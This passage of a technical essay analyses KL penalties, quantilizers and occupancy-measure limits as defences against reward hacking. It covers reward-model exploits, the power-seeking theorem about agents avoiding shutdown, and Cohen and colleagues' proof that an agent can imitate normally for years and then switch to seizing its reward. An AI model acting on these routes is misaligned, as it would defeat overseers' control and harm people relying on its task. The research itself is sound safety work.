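Many recent recipes for training models to reason leave the penalty out. They usually follow *DAPO* (2025), an open training system that removes the KL term from GRPO and allows the lower and upper clipping limits to differ. *DAPO* argues that RLHF is meant to align a model without moving it far from its starting point, whereas a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far, so the restriction is unnecessary. Dropping the penalty also saves memory, because developers no longer need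 to run a reference model.

DAPO's choice of reward is a better argument for removing the KL penalty than the distance the policy moves, which is a weak argument because the penalty exists to limit that distance. DAPO scores an answer 1 if it matches the known solution and −1 if it does not, which avoids the errors of a learned reward model. If the checker is right about every answer, there are no exploits for the penalty to contain.

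Papers from 2026 continue to leave out the KL penalty. *FIPO* uses DAPO as its main baseline. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* turns the penalty off in both the reward and the loss, although its code still computes the reference model's probabilities. According to Shah and colleagues, the training library Prime-RL appears to have removed its KL loss altogether.

But a program that checks final answers is still a proxy for good reasoning. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that models trained with GRPO and a small β tended to give minimal answers, sometimes with no reasoning, which still earned a positive reward. The paper attributes this to the way GRPO averages its loss over each answer, which favours short ones, and reports that DAPO's token-level average reduces the problem. When the same researchers removed the penalty and compared only two answers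 per prompt, the policy moved far from its earlier behaviour, wrote shorter answers and performed poorly. So the harm from removing the penalty depends partly on the other training settings.

### Recipes that keep it

A strong penalty reduces accuracy when the checker is reliable. With rewards of 1 and 0 and β = 1, the optimal policy answers a question correctly only 73% of the time if the base does so half the time. At β = 0.05, it multiplies the base's odds of a right answer by about 485 million, so it is almost always right, provided the base ever is. Shah and colleagues also found that performance fell as β rose. In a further test on predicting the inputs and outputs of computer code, training without a penalty worked best.

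The penalty was more useful when the training data were out of date. Large training runs are often asynchronous, with some machines generating answers from an old copy of the policy while others update the current one. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle with answers from policies up to 5, 10 or 20 updates old. Training could become unstable without a penalty, but stayed stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, at β = 0.005. Keeping training stable is a different benefit from preventing exploits.

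A KL penalty can also reduce forgetting. *APO* (2025) compared training with and without the penalty for a model that reasons about images and text. Without the penalty, the model learned faster and scored higher on a visual mathematics test for most of the run, but its score later began to fall while the penalised model's kept rising. The penalised model was consistently better on general benchmarks, but its reasoning improved less. The results come from one family of tasks.

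There is less evidence on how KL penalties affect diversity. Shah and colleagues found that policies trained with k1 in the reward were less random than those trained with k3 in the loss, but performed better. A policy can also collapse onto a few answers when β is very small, so the use of a KL penalty is only weak evidence that a model's outputs will be varied.

Some developers keep the penalty but change the policy it is measured against. Shah and colleagues note that regularly replacing the reference model with the current policy can close the performance gap between training with and without the penalty. Zhang measures the penalty against the version of the policy that generated the answer, so there is no frozen reference model. This suits asynchronous training, where the code already has to compare that version with the current policy.

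Moving the reference also removes the limit on total distance. Suppose that training reaches the optimum for a given β, and the developers then make the result the new reference and repeat. Each round multiplies an output's probability by another factor of exp(r(y)/β), before rescaling. After k rounds the policy is proportional to

π0(y) exp(k r(y)/β)

which is what a single round with a penalty of β/k would have produced. In the running example, ten rounds at β = 20 give the same policy as one round at β = 2, with the exploit at 1.8%. Twenty rounds match β = 1, and the exploit reaches 99.7%. Real runs seldom reach the optimum between resets, so the change would be slower, but each reset still accepts whatever the policy has learned so far as the new standard of normal behaviour.

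### What laboratories leave out

OpenAI's early papers gave the value of β, and open projects such as DAPO publish their full settings. Developers of leading commercial models do not usually publish details such as whether they penalise divergence, which reference model they use and how often they replace it. Published recipes are therefore a better guide to open research than to the models most people use. Even a published β would be hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards, how the divergence was estimated, where the penalty was applied in the code and how long the run lasted. The finished policy's divergence from the reference model would be more informative.

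## Agents that act over many steps

An agent that books travel, writes software or designs a bridge takes many steps, and each one can change what happens next. Limiting each step can still allow a sequence of steps that is very unlikely under the base distribution.

Suppose an agent designs a bridge by choosing 20 components one at a time. Each can be heavy or light, and the base distribution picks either with equal probability. The evaluator gives one point for each light component, because light ones are cheaper. The bridge is safe unless all 20 are light, which happens in about one in a million designs drawn from the base distribution.

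A quantilizer that designs a bridge one component at a time with q = 0.5 keeps the better-scoring half of its options at each step, so it always picks the light version of each component. It never makes a choice more than twice as likely as it was under the base distribution, but every bridge it designs is unsafe.

### How small changes multiply

The density ratio of a whole trajectory τ is the product of the ratios at each step:

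π(τ)/π0(τ) = Π π(a_t | h_t)/π0(a_t | h_t)

where a_t is the action at step t and h_t is everything that came before it. The environment's responses also affect how likely a trajectory is, but they have the same probabilities under both policies and cancel out. *InterQ-RL* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, uses the same identity for agents that alternate between writing text and receiving feedback.

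With q = 0.5, each factor can be as large as 2, so over 20 steps the ratio can reach 2^20, or 1,048,576. Each step adds at most log 2 to the KL divergence, so the total can reach 20 × log 2, or 13.9 nats. This is slightly more than the 13.8 nats that the maximiser in the running example needed to produce a one-in-a-million exploit every time.

When each step is quantilized separately, the increase in risk depends on how many unusual actions the harm requires. If one bad action is enough, quantilizing each step at q = 0.1 makes that action at most ten times as likely at each step. The total risk also rises at most about tenfold, provided the earlier steps don't lead the agent into more dangerous situations. But suppose the harm takes three unusual actions in a row, each with a probability of 1% under the base distribution. The harm then happens once in a million attempts under the base distribution.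 The quantilizer can make each action 10% likely, which raises the rate to once in a thousand.

MIRI reports Taylor's earlier finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. It helps to assume that the games are independent and that both the proxy rewards and the hidden costs add up across them. Quantilizing each game separately then multiplies each game's hidden cost, and therefore the total, by at most 1/q. The bridge example breaks this assumption because no single light component is dangerous on its own.

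A KL penalty summed over all steps limits the whole trajectory. With a separate KL budget for each step, the total can keep growing, so 0.1 nats per step comes to 13.8 nats after 138 steps. An agent that runs for a long time therefore needs a budget for its whole lifetime, which is harder to set when the base distribution is itself a learned imitator.

### Quantilizing the whole course of action

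The designers could treat a complete bridge design as one output and sample from the top tenth of such designs, instead of limiting each step.

| Method | Average number of light components | Probability that all 20 are light |
|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 10 | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| Quantilize each step, q = 0.5 | 20 | Certain |
| Quantilize each step, q = 0.891 | 11.2 | 1 in 105,000 |
| Quantilize whole designs, q = 0.1 | 13.9 | 1 in 105,000 |
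| KL penalty on whole designs, β = 1.23 | 13.9 | 1 in 1,500 |

The value 0.891 is the twentieth root of 0.1, so that row has the same worst case as quantilizing whole designs at q = 0.1. But it gains only 1.2 light components over the base, while quantilizing whole designs gains 3.9. Spreading a cap evenly over the steps loses most of the gain because it raises the probability of many designs with mediocre totals.

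Quantilizing a whole course of action also becomes less useful as the course gets longer, because good and bad choices tend to cancel out, leaving even the best tenth of sequences close to average. With 2,000 components, the top tenth of designs would average about 1,039 light ones, hardly more than the base distribution's 1,000.

Quantilizing whole trajectories also takes more computation. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 needs to generate about ten complete trajectories for each one it uses. This is easy when the output is a design on paper, but an agent that sends emails or moves money can't act out ten trajectories and keep the best. It needs a simulator, and any errors in the simulator become errors in the proxy reward.

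If an agent commits to a list of 20 actions and the third one fails, it still carries out the remaining 17. To let the agent react, designers can quantilize over policies, which are complete rules for what to do in each situation. With a language model, they could fix the random seed in advance, so that each seed determines how the model responds to whatever happens. They would then draw many seeds, estimate the average proxy reward of each in simulation, and pick one at random from the best tenth. No trajectory becomes more than ten times as likely as under the base distribution. But each seed needs many simulated runs, because a single good run may have been lucky.

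The agent could also decide at each step while tracking how much of a total cap it has used. With a cap of 1,000, it could quantilize any three steps at q = 0.1 and follow the base distribution for the rest. This lets it be selective only at the decisions that matter most, provided it can recognise them. Carey's game-playing quantilizers instead selected among whole attempts.

### Limiting where the agent spends its time

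Designers can also limit which situations the agent reaches, whatever route it takes. Researchers usually describe an agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, and fixed probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. Rewards further in the future count for less: a reward t steps ahead has weight γ^t, where γ is a number below 1. The share of its discounted time that a policy spends in state s is

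μ_π(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t P(the agent is in state s at step t)

This distribution is the policy's *occupancy measure*. The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. If the reward depends only on the state, the policy's average reward is Σ μ_π(s)R(s), so states can take the role that outputs had in earlier sections.

Vanessa Kosoy used this idea to extend quantilizers to finite Markov decision processes. She assumes that each state has an unknown, non-negative penalty and that the average penalty under the base policy is at most k. As with Taylor's bound, the worst case puts the whole penalty on the state whose share of the agent's time has grown by the largest factor. A "quantilal" policy has the best guarantee against this, so it maximises

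Σ μ_π(s) R(s) − k × max_s μ_π(s)/μ_0(s)

where μ_0 is the base policy's occupancy measure. If the agent could jump to any state at will, the answer would be an ordinary quantilizer that samples from the top fraction of states. A real agent has to travel, so it can't spend half its time in a distant state without also spending time on the way there.

Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, shows how to find the best policy with a linear programme, a standard type of problem that computers solve efficiently. The unknowns are V, the guaranteed value, and φ(s, a), the share of time the agent spends in state s and taking action a. The shares must be non-negative and add up to 1, and states that the base never visits get no time. For every state t, the time spent there must match the time from starting or arriving there:

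Σ φ(t, a) = (1 − γ) × P(start in t) + γ Σ φ(s, a) P(t | s, a)

For every state s that the base visits, V can be at most the average reward minus k μ_π(s)/μ_0(s). The computer maximises V within these limits. In each state, the policy then takes each action with probability equal to that action's share of the time spent there. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* proves that the computation time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

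When rewards are discounted in this way, a quantilal policy's choice of action doesn't need to depend on anything but the current state, not even the number of steps taken. Optimal policies have the same property, but a quantilal policy may have to randomise, as an ordinary quantilizer does. Its guaranteed value changes continuously with the rewards, the transition probabilities and k, so a slight error in any of them has a slight effect on the guarantee.

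The main restriction is that hidden costs must belong to single states and add up over time. In the bridge example, the state has to record how many components the agent has chosen and how many of those are light. This makes 231 states, which a computer can handle easily. But the designers would record this only if they suspected that the number of light components matters. To be safe against any dangerous combination, they would have to record the full sequence of choices, which makes about 2.1 million states for 20 two-way choices. The method also requires them to know the transition probabilities and how often the base policy visits each state.

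### Choosing a state at random

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) also quantilize over states, but their base distribution gives equal weight to every state instead of imitating people. They study agents whose observed reward is wrong in some states. For example, a household robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

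Their agent wanders at random until it has visited every state. It then picks one at random from all those with an observed reward of at least δ, goes there and stays. Suppose that all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that at most c of the N states have corrupt rewards. Suppose also that at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ, for every value of δ. At least (1 − δ)N states are then good enough to choose from, apart from any that corruption hides. In the worst case, all c corrupt states are among the agent's options and have a true reward of zero, so the average true reward is at least

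δ(1 − c/((1 − δ)N))

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(c/N), which guarantees an average of (1 − √(c/N))². If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the guaranteed average is about 0.94. Under the same conditions, an agent that maximises the observed reward may get almost nothing.

The guarantee depends on how the designers divide the world into states. If one corrupt situation comes in a thousand trivially different versions, it counts as a thousand corrupt states. The model also doesn't allow negative rewards, so it leaves out disasters like the loss of 1,000 in the running example.

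Most agents can't collect a high reward by staying in one state. Everitt and colleagues explain that picking at random among high-reward policies can fail too. If there are many ways to reach and leave the same corrupt state, most of the high-reward policies get their reward from it. Their general method therefore looks for policies that get their rewards from separate groups of states, and favours policies with larger groups. This method also has a guarantee, but it is weak if the agent spends much of its time travelling. They describe the method as unsuitable for practical use, because it has to estimate the value of every policy that chooses actions based only on the current state.

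The experiment tested the simpler method on a small grid. One tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9, and its empty tiles were worth 0.1. The experiment compared the quantilizers with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, and with a "softmax" version of Q-learning that chooses actions more randomly. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs.

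| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile, and randomising the actions helped only a little. The quantilizers did much better when there were several goal tiles. With one goal tile, their rule of choosing randomly between it and the corrupt tile should average 0.45, but they scored lower, and much lower at δ = 0.8. The theory recommends that threshold, but a grid with so few rewarding tiles doesn't meet its assumptions.

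Individual runs varied widely around these averages. With four goal tiles and δ = 0.2, the standard deviation was 0.35, about what we would expect if four-fifths of the runs settled on a goal tile and the rest stayed on the corrupt one.

### Why similar actions can lead to different places

In practice, designers usually limit how far an agent's action probabilities move from the base policy's, because these probabilities are easy to calculate. Laidlaw and colleagues show how this can fail in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, where the proxy reward prioritises saving money on insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step takes almost the same actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

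They also prove that, for any divergence in a broad class and any scaling of the penalty, there are cases where a policy scores higher than the base policy on the penalised objective but gets less true reward. In their construction, the agent can leave a good state for a bad one from which it can't return. With γ = 0.99, the base policy has a 1% chance of leaving at each step and the new policy has a 2% chance. If both start in the good state, the base policy spends half of its discounted time there and the new policy spends a third.

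The penalty in this proof averages the divergence over time, which explains much of the failure. In the example, the average KL divergence between the action distributions is 0.0013 nats, while the divergence between the distributions of visited states is 0.057 nats, more than 40 times as large. Summing the discounted divergences instead of averaging them gives 0.13 nats. This sum is never smaller than the KL divergence between the distributions of visited states, so limiting it also limits how far those distributions can move apart.

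### A chi-squared limit on visited states

Laidlaw and colleagues propose limiting the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures, counting pairs of states and actions. Let ρ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, and X the chi-squared divergence. If the new policy visits only pairs that the base policy also visits, then

(gain in true reward)/σ_true ≥ (1/ρ) × [(gain in proxy reward)/σ_proxy − √((1 − ρ²)X)]

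where each σ is a reward's standard deviation under the base policy. To see why, rescale both rewards to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy. The part of the proxy that the true reward does not predict then has a variance of 1 − ρ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average under the new policy is at most √((1 − ρ²)X). Any further gain in the proxy must come from the true reward.

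We can apply this to the running example by treating its three outputs as states. The correlation is 0.49, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a chi-squared divergence of 9. The theorem guarantees a gain in true utility of at least 0.91 over the base distribution, and the actual gain is 1.79. But the exploit alone lowers the correlation to 0.49, and it accounts for nearly three quarters of the variance in true utility. In a sample with no exploits, the correlation would be exactly 1, and designers using the formula would conclude that they need no penalty.

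Under the theorem, the recommended objective is the average proxy reward minus λ√X, with λ = σ_proxy √(1 − ρ²). *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, explains that the penalty keeps the policy close to the base when the correlation is weak. The possible gain is also small in that case. With X = 1, the guaranteed improvement is at most 0.5 standard deviations of the true reward when ρ = 0.8, and at most 0.15 when ρ = 0.3. In some environments no policy has a positive guarantee, even though better policies exist.

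Designers can rarely calculate occupancy measures directly. Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm, ORPO, trains a second network to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's. A perfect network would output the logarithm of the density ratio, and ORPO uses the output to lower the reward for states and actions that the new policy visits too often. Training alternates between this network and the policy. To keep training stable, the researchers limit the size of the correction and discard the top and bottom 1% of values when they estimate X. This is reasonable for training, but a rare exploit would show up in the discarded values.

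### What the experiments found

Laidlaw and colleagues tested four environments that involve many steps:

- In the traffic simulator, automated cars try to join a motorway. A car can raise the average speed, at the expense of commute times, by stopping on the slip road and blocking everyone behind it.
- In the pandemic simulator, the agent sets lockdown rules and the proxy leaves out their political cost.
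- The glucose simulator is the one described above.
- In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes but can stand in a sprinkler that makes them all look watered.

The base policies for the first three imitated, respectively, a model of human drivers, a mixture of real and hand-written government strategies, and a standard insulin controller. For the tomatoes, the researchers trained a policy on the true reward and then made it act randomly 10% of the time. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with each method at its best penalty strength. Higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

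| Method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy with no limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL limit on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared limit on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| KL limit on states and actions visited | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared limit on states and actions visited | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
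| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Limiting both visited states and actions worked better than limiting actions alone in every environment. The difference was largest for glucose, where limits on actions did no better than the base policy. There, the chi-squared limit on visited states and actions closed about 86% of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward, but in the pandemic simulator it closed only 11%. Limiting visited states alone gave less consistent results. It did better than the combined limit in the pandemic simulator, but in traffic the chi-squared version scored −2.18, barely above the base policy.

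These results use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which designers normally cannot measure. In the traffic simulator, the best strength for the chi-squared limit on visited states and actions was 0.00004. At 0.00001, the score was −54.35, almost as bad as with no limit. The limit on actions alone had already failed at 0.00004, so the limit on visited states and actions left more room for error.

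### Language models that use tools

For a chatbot that writes one answer to each prompt, a limit on actions and a limit on visited states are the same. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this also holds for KL divergence if we count each token as an action and add up the divergences, because each state is then the text so far, which only one sequence of tokens can produce. When they tested a small chatbot, its median score from a larger reward model was 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty, compared with 16.37 for the base model. In one of the five KL runs, the chatbot's answers beat the base model's only 12% of the time. But their code puts the k3 estimate in the loss, which according to Tang and Munos's analysis limits the forward KL instead of the standard one, so the KL results aren't a clean test of the usual penalty.

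Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two kinds of limit to differ once language models hold long conversations or use tools, but didn't test this. A limited search found no tests of quantilizers on language-model agents that use tools.

Whether the limits differ depends on what counts as a state. If the state is the agent's full transcript, including every reply from its tools, then only one sequence of events leads to it, and the environment's probabilities cancel as they do in the identity from *InterQ-RL*. A KL limit summed over the agent's own tokens is then also a limit on the transcripts it reaches. But this limit also counts harmless differences, such as two wordings of the same email, and over thousands of tokens these could use up most of the allowed KL. Designers could instead define the state by the agent's effects, such as which files it has changed and how much money it has spent.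 The agent could then vary its wording freely, but the limit would not cover any harm that the definition leaves out.

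## What the base distribution must rule out

KL penalties, density-ratio caps and limits on visited states all restrict how much more often a behaviour occurs under the policy than under the base distribution. They give little protection if harmful behaviour is already fairly common under the base distribution, so the protection depends heavily on which base the designers choose.

### How a good base protects the evaluator

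An agent that searches every possible plan for the highest rating needs an evaluator with no flaws. A quantilizer can use a much weaker one if exploits are rare under the base distribution, because it picks them at most 1/q times as often as that distribution does, however high they score. The evaluator still has to rank ordinary plans sensibly, but it can be wrong about almost everything else.

Suppose we want pictures of faces and have a classifier that scores how much an image looks like one. A search over all possible arrangements of pixels will probably find patterns that score extremely well but look nothing like faces. But if we draw 10,000 images from a model trained on photographs of faces and keep the five with the highest scores, they will very likely still be faces. The same patterns would still fool the classifier, but the image model hardly ever produces them.

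Picking the best of 10,000 draws amounts to about 13 bits of selection, because 2^13 is roughly 10,000. If one draw in a million is an exploit, this raises the chance of selecting an exploit to about 1% at most. Designers can therefore select freely as long as they use far fewer bits than it takes to find an exploit, but they need a rough estimate of that number.

Exploits are plausibly rare among the plans of a well-trained planner, because honest and fraudulent ways of reaching a goal usually involve different steps. A planner that has learned from honest ways of earning money will mostly propose more of them, and forging banknotes takes different equipment and skills. But designers want a planner flexible enough to suggest opening a print shop, and such a planner might also suggest forgery. The more inventive the base distribution is, the less safely we can assume that it rarely produces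 exploits.

The protection also weakens if the designers have already trained the base distribution on the evaluator's scores. An image model rewarded for high classifier scores would learn the patterns that fool the classifier, and many of its next 10,000 images might contain them. The same problem can arise when developers replace the reference model during training. *ARMOR* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with DAPO and used the best checkpoint so far as the reference. Penalising distance from the original base model had made performance deteriorate quickly. If the reward had come from a learned model instead of a program that checks answers, part of that checkpoint's score might have come from exploits.

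### When every plan is equally likely

Critics of quantilizers ask which base distribution and which q would fill the top fraction mostly with good plans. They doubt that any q would work if the base distribution gives every possible plan the same probability.

A simple count shows why a uniform base distribution can fail. Consider plans of 50 steps, with ten possible actions at each step. Suppose a good plan has to get 40 particular steps right, while an exploit needs only ten, after which the agent can do anything. Exploits then make up one plan in 10^10 and good plans one in 10^40. If exploits also score highest, a quantilizer with q = 10^−10 always picks one. With q = 10^−9, it picks an exploit 10% of the time and gibberish nearly all the rest of the time. No value of q gives good plans a noticeable share. Everitt and colleagues got a guarantee from a uniform base, but their base was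 over states, and they assumed that most states were good.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* proves a more general result about uniform bases. It illustrates this with a game of Pac-Man that has three possible endings. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can reach either a cherry or an apple. We can assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these endings in six ways. A maximiser keeps Pac-Man alive under four of the six, because he survives in two of the three endings. A quantilizer with q = 2/3 picks at random between the best two endings. Pac-Man then always survives under two of the assignments and has an even chance under the other four, so death is never the likelier result.

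The theorem covers any set of outcomes that contains n copies of a smaller set, as the cherry and apple endings are two copies of the single ghost ending. Shuffling any utility function's values among the outcomes in every possible way produces at least n times as many versions that make a quantilizer favour the larger set as versions that make it favour the smaller one. An agent that stays switched on and gathers resources can reach far more outcomes than one that people have shut down, so for most goals a quantilizer of this kind would tend to stay on. The paper proves the same result for best-of-n with uniform draws and for an agent that chooses outcomes with probability proportional to the exponential of their utility, which is the optimal policy under a KL penalty with a uniform base.

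The theorem counts goals, so it doesn't give the probability that an agent with one particular goal will resist shutdown. It also depends heavily on the uniform base. Even at q = 1, where there is no optimisation, a uniform choice among the three endings keeps Pac-Man alive two thirds of the time, so the tendency to stay alive is already in the base distribution and quantilizing doesn't remove it.

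A different base can reverse the result. Suppose the ghost represents shutdown, and the base distribution accepts shutdown 99.9% of the time and reaches each of the other two endings 0.05% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 then accepts shutdown at least 99.8% of the time under all six assignments of utility. The theorem is therefore a good reason to avoid uniform bases, but not bases that imitate people who would accept being switched off.

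### When short plans are likelier

Designers could instead make the base distribution favour simple plans. Suppose each plan is a computer program, and the base gives a program of n bits a probability of 2^−n. Quantilizing over this base is nearly the same as maximising with a limit on plan length.

The best program of at most n bits has base probability at least 2^−n, so every plan in the top 2^−n of the base distribution scores at least as well as that program. A quantilizer with q = 2^−n therefore always matches or beats the n-bit maximiser.

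The maximiser can also match the quantilizer if it has a few more bits. It can write a short instruction to generate a pseudo-random list of samples from the base distribution, followed by the position in the list of the first sample that falls in the top fraction. About one sample in 2^n is in that fraction, so the position takes about n bits.

A quantilizer therefore scores about as well as a maximiser limited to log2(1/q) bits of output, plus a constant. The log2(1/q) term is 3.3 bits when q is 0.1 and 20 bits, less than three characters of ordinary text, when q is one in a million. Critics conclude that quantilizing adds little to the older idea of limiting how much an AI can output. They have a point, because a short program can still be dangerous. If the highest-scoring exploit is a 15-bit program, its base probability is one in 32,768, and a quantilizer with q at or below that level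 runs it every time.

Half of this argument fails if the base distribution imitates people. Being short then doesn't make a program more likely, so an n-bit maximiser might find a dangerous program that the quantilizer would almost never choose. The other half still holds, since n bits are enough to pick one of 2^n samples of human-like plans. This is the same as picking the best of 2^n draws. Its risk depends on how many of the samples are dangerous, so the number of bits is of little use for judging risk until we know what options they select from.

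### The gap between a person and an imitator

A base distribution that imitates people avoids the strongest forms of both objections, though it may still include harms that people commonly cause. The demonstrators only need to avoid the outcomes that the designers want to prevent, even if they are untrustworthy in other ways. For instance, a person drafting a report would not try to take control of the company's servers.

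But designers never have the person's own distribution, only a model trained to predict what the person does. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this difference can undo the protection.

They begin with a coin. Suppose the demonstrator always shows tails, and the imitator shows tails 99.5% of the time and heads 0.5% of the time. Write π_D for the demonstrator's distribution. The imitator is very accurate:

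KL(π_D‖π0) = log(1/0.995) = 0.005 nats

Now let the policy copy the imitator exactly, so that KL(π‖π0) is zero. Its divergence from the demonstrator, KL(π‖π_D), is still infinite, because the policy sometimes shows heads and the demonstrator never does. This holds however small the policy's probability of heads is. KL divergence is therefore unlike distance on a map, where two places that are both close to a third must be close to each other.

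Training an imitator reduces KL(π_D‖π0), which rises very little when the imitator gives a small probability to outputs that the demonstrator never produces. In the running example, if the human demonstrator would never produce the exploit and the imitator gives it one chance in a million, this adds only a millionth of a nat to the divergence. The optimal policy at β = 2 then has a KL divergence of 0.235 nats from the imitator but an infinite divergence from the demonstrator.

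### What an imitator must allow in a new situation

The coin example shows only that such a gap can exist. Cohen and colleagues' main theorem shows that an ideal imitator must have one, and that a reward maximiser can exploit it with only a small KL penalty.

The imitator in the theorem is Bayesian. It starts with a collection of models of the demonstrator and gives each one a prior weight. As it watches the demonstrator, it raises the weights of models that predicted well and lowers the others. Its prediction is the weighted average of the models' predictions. Cohen and colleagues use the most general version, Solomonoff induction. The collection then includes every model that a program can compute, and an n-bit program has a prior weight of 2^−n. Shorter programs again start with more weight, but the imitator has now seen human data. The data greatly reduce the weight of programs that predicted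 badly, but they cannot lower the weight of a program that behaves like a person until something new happens and only then behaves differently.

Cohen and colleagues define an event as any condition on the history so far, such as "the next action will probably send an email to the White House". An event is unprecedented if it has never happened before. For an agent trained on records up to 2025, the first day of 2030 would count. The theorem concerns an event E that happens for the first time after the human demonstrations have ended. It also involves a utility function U, such as the sum of the agent's rewards, and a target value v just below the highest expected utility that any policy could get. Write K(x) for the number of bits in the shortest program that computes x, and let

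Δ = d + K(U) + K(E) + K(vz)

where z is the probability that the Bayesian model gave to the history so far and d is a constant. Then some policy gets more than v from that point on, and its KL divergence from the imitator, summed over the rest of its life, is less than Δ log 2 nats. (The printed theorem divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which is a looser bound than the proof supports.)

The proof works by constructing rival models of the demonstrator:

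1. Take any program in the imitator's collection. Write a new version that behaves identically until E happens and then searches for a policy worth more than v and follows it.
2. The new version needs extra code to recognise E, calculate U, store the target and run the search. This adds at most Δ bits, so its prior weight is at least 2^−Δ times the original's.
3. Until E happens, both versions make exactly the same predictions. No amount of earlier data can change the ratio of their weights.
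4. Do this for every program in the collection. When E happens, the new versions together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight, and all of them predict that the demonstrator will now maximise U.
5. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the maximising policy gives it. The density ratio is at most 2^Δ, and its logarithm is Δ log 2.

The bound does not depend on the demonstrator's character or the length of the agent's life. Even if the people in the data would never consider seizing control of a reward signal, the imitator cannot rule out that they would do so on the first day of 2030. An agent can also save its whole divergence budget for that day, because it uses none while it imitates the base. It can therefore behave normally for years and then switch.

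The result is worrying only if near-maximal reward is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues assume that it is, because an agent trying to guarantee its reward permanently may have to prevent people from interfering. They also argue that a program for pursuing reward is short, since adding up rewards takes little code. The last term of Δ is harder to interpret. The target v can vary, so some value of v may make vz a simple number, possibly with less reward.

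Cohen and colleagues do not estimate Δ for any real agent. If it were 30 bits (about 20.8 nats), a lifetime budget of 20.8 nats would allow the agent to maximise U with certainty once E happened. A budget of 2.303 nats, the divergence of a quantilizer with q = 0.1, would let it do so at least 11% of the time, by deciding at random whether to switch.

A density-ratio cap on the agent's whole life protects better, because it multiplies the imitator's leftover probability of the bad outcome by at most 1/q. However, k in Taylor's guarantee must now cover the imitator's hidden cost, which includes this leftover probability even if the demonstrator's is zero, so designers cannot estimate that cost by watching the demonstrator.

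### Why more data helps so slowly

The amount of data an imitator has does not appear in the bound. More data affects safety only because more things have already happened, so the simplest event that is still unprecedented is more complicated. Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing the simplest new thing that happened to you last month with the simplest new thing that happened in your second month of life.

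The complexity of the simplest event still to come provably grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. The proof needs only events of the form "it is now step T". Some enormous values of T have very short descriptions, such as ten to the power of a googol. In general, n bits are enough to describe some future step until the data runs past the largest number that any n-bit program can print, and that number grows faster than any computable function of n.

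The proposition allows the event to be so far in the future that no real agent would still be running. But a more realistic version is almost as discouraging. Suppose the agent runs for at least as many steps as its training data contain. In that time it will reach a step whose number is a power of two, which we can describe by giving just the exponent. After a million steps of data, the next power of two is 2^20, and after a trillion it is 2^40. Writing 40 instead of 20 takes one or two more bits, so a million times as much data raises this bound on the safe KL budget by about one nat.

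Developers can keep an agent's tasks short and familiar so that it encounters fewer new situations. This is much harder for an agent that works in the open world. Cohen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

### Why total variation is worse

Switching to total variation distance, which ignores how rare an output is, would not help. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only actions that maximise expected utility become more likely. Moving one percentage point of probability uses the same amount of the limit wherever it goes, so the optimiser always does best by moving it to the highest-scoring action.

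This happens even if the base distribution is the trusted person rather than an imitation. In the running example, a limit of 0.1 allows the policy to move ten percentage points of probability from the ordinary output to the exploit, which lowers the expected true utility to about −98.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same weakness in a real language model, the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, which was trained only to predict text. In their experiment, a reinforcement-learning agent controlled a teacher's words in a conversation with a student, and the unmodified model wrote the student's replies. A separate model scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

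They first tried a fixed KL penalty per token and could not find a setting that worked. Once the agent discovered a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty was too small to matter, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning anything. So they built a strict KL budget into the agent, with a total of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. For each token, the agent proposed changes to the base model's probabilities and chose how much of its remaining budget to use. The code then mixed the altered distribution with the original one to keep the divergence at the chosen amount.

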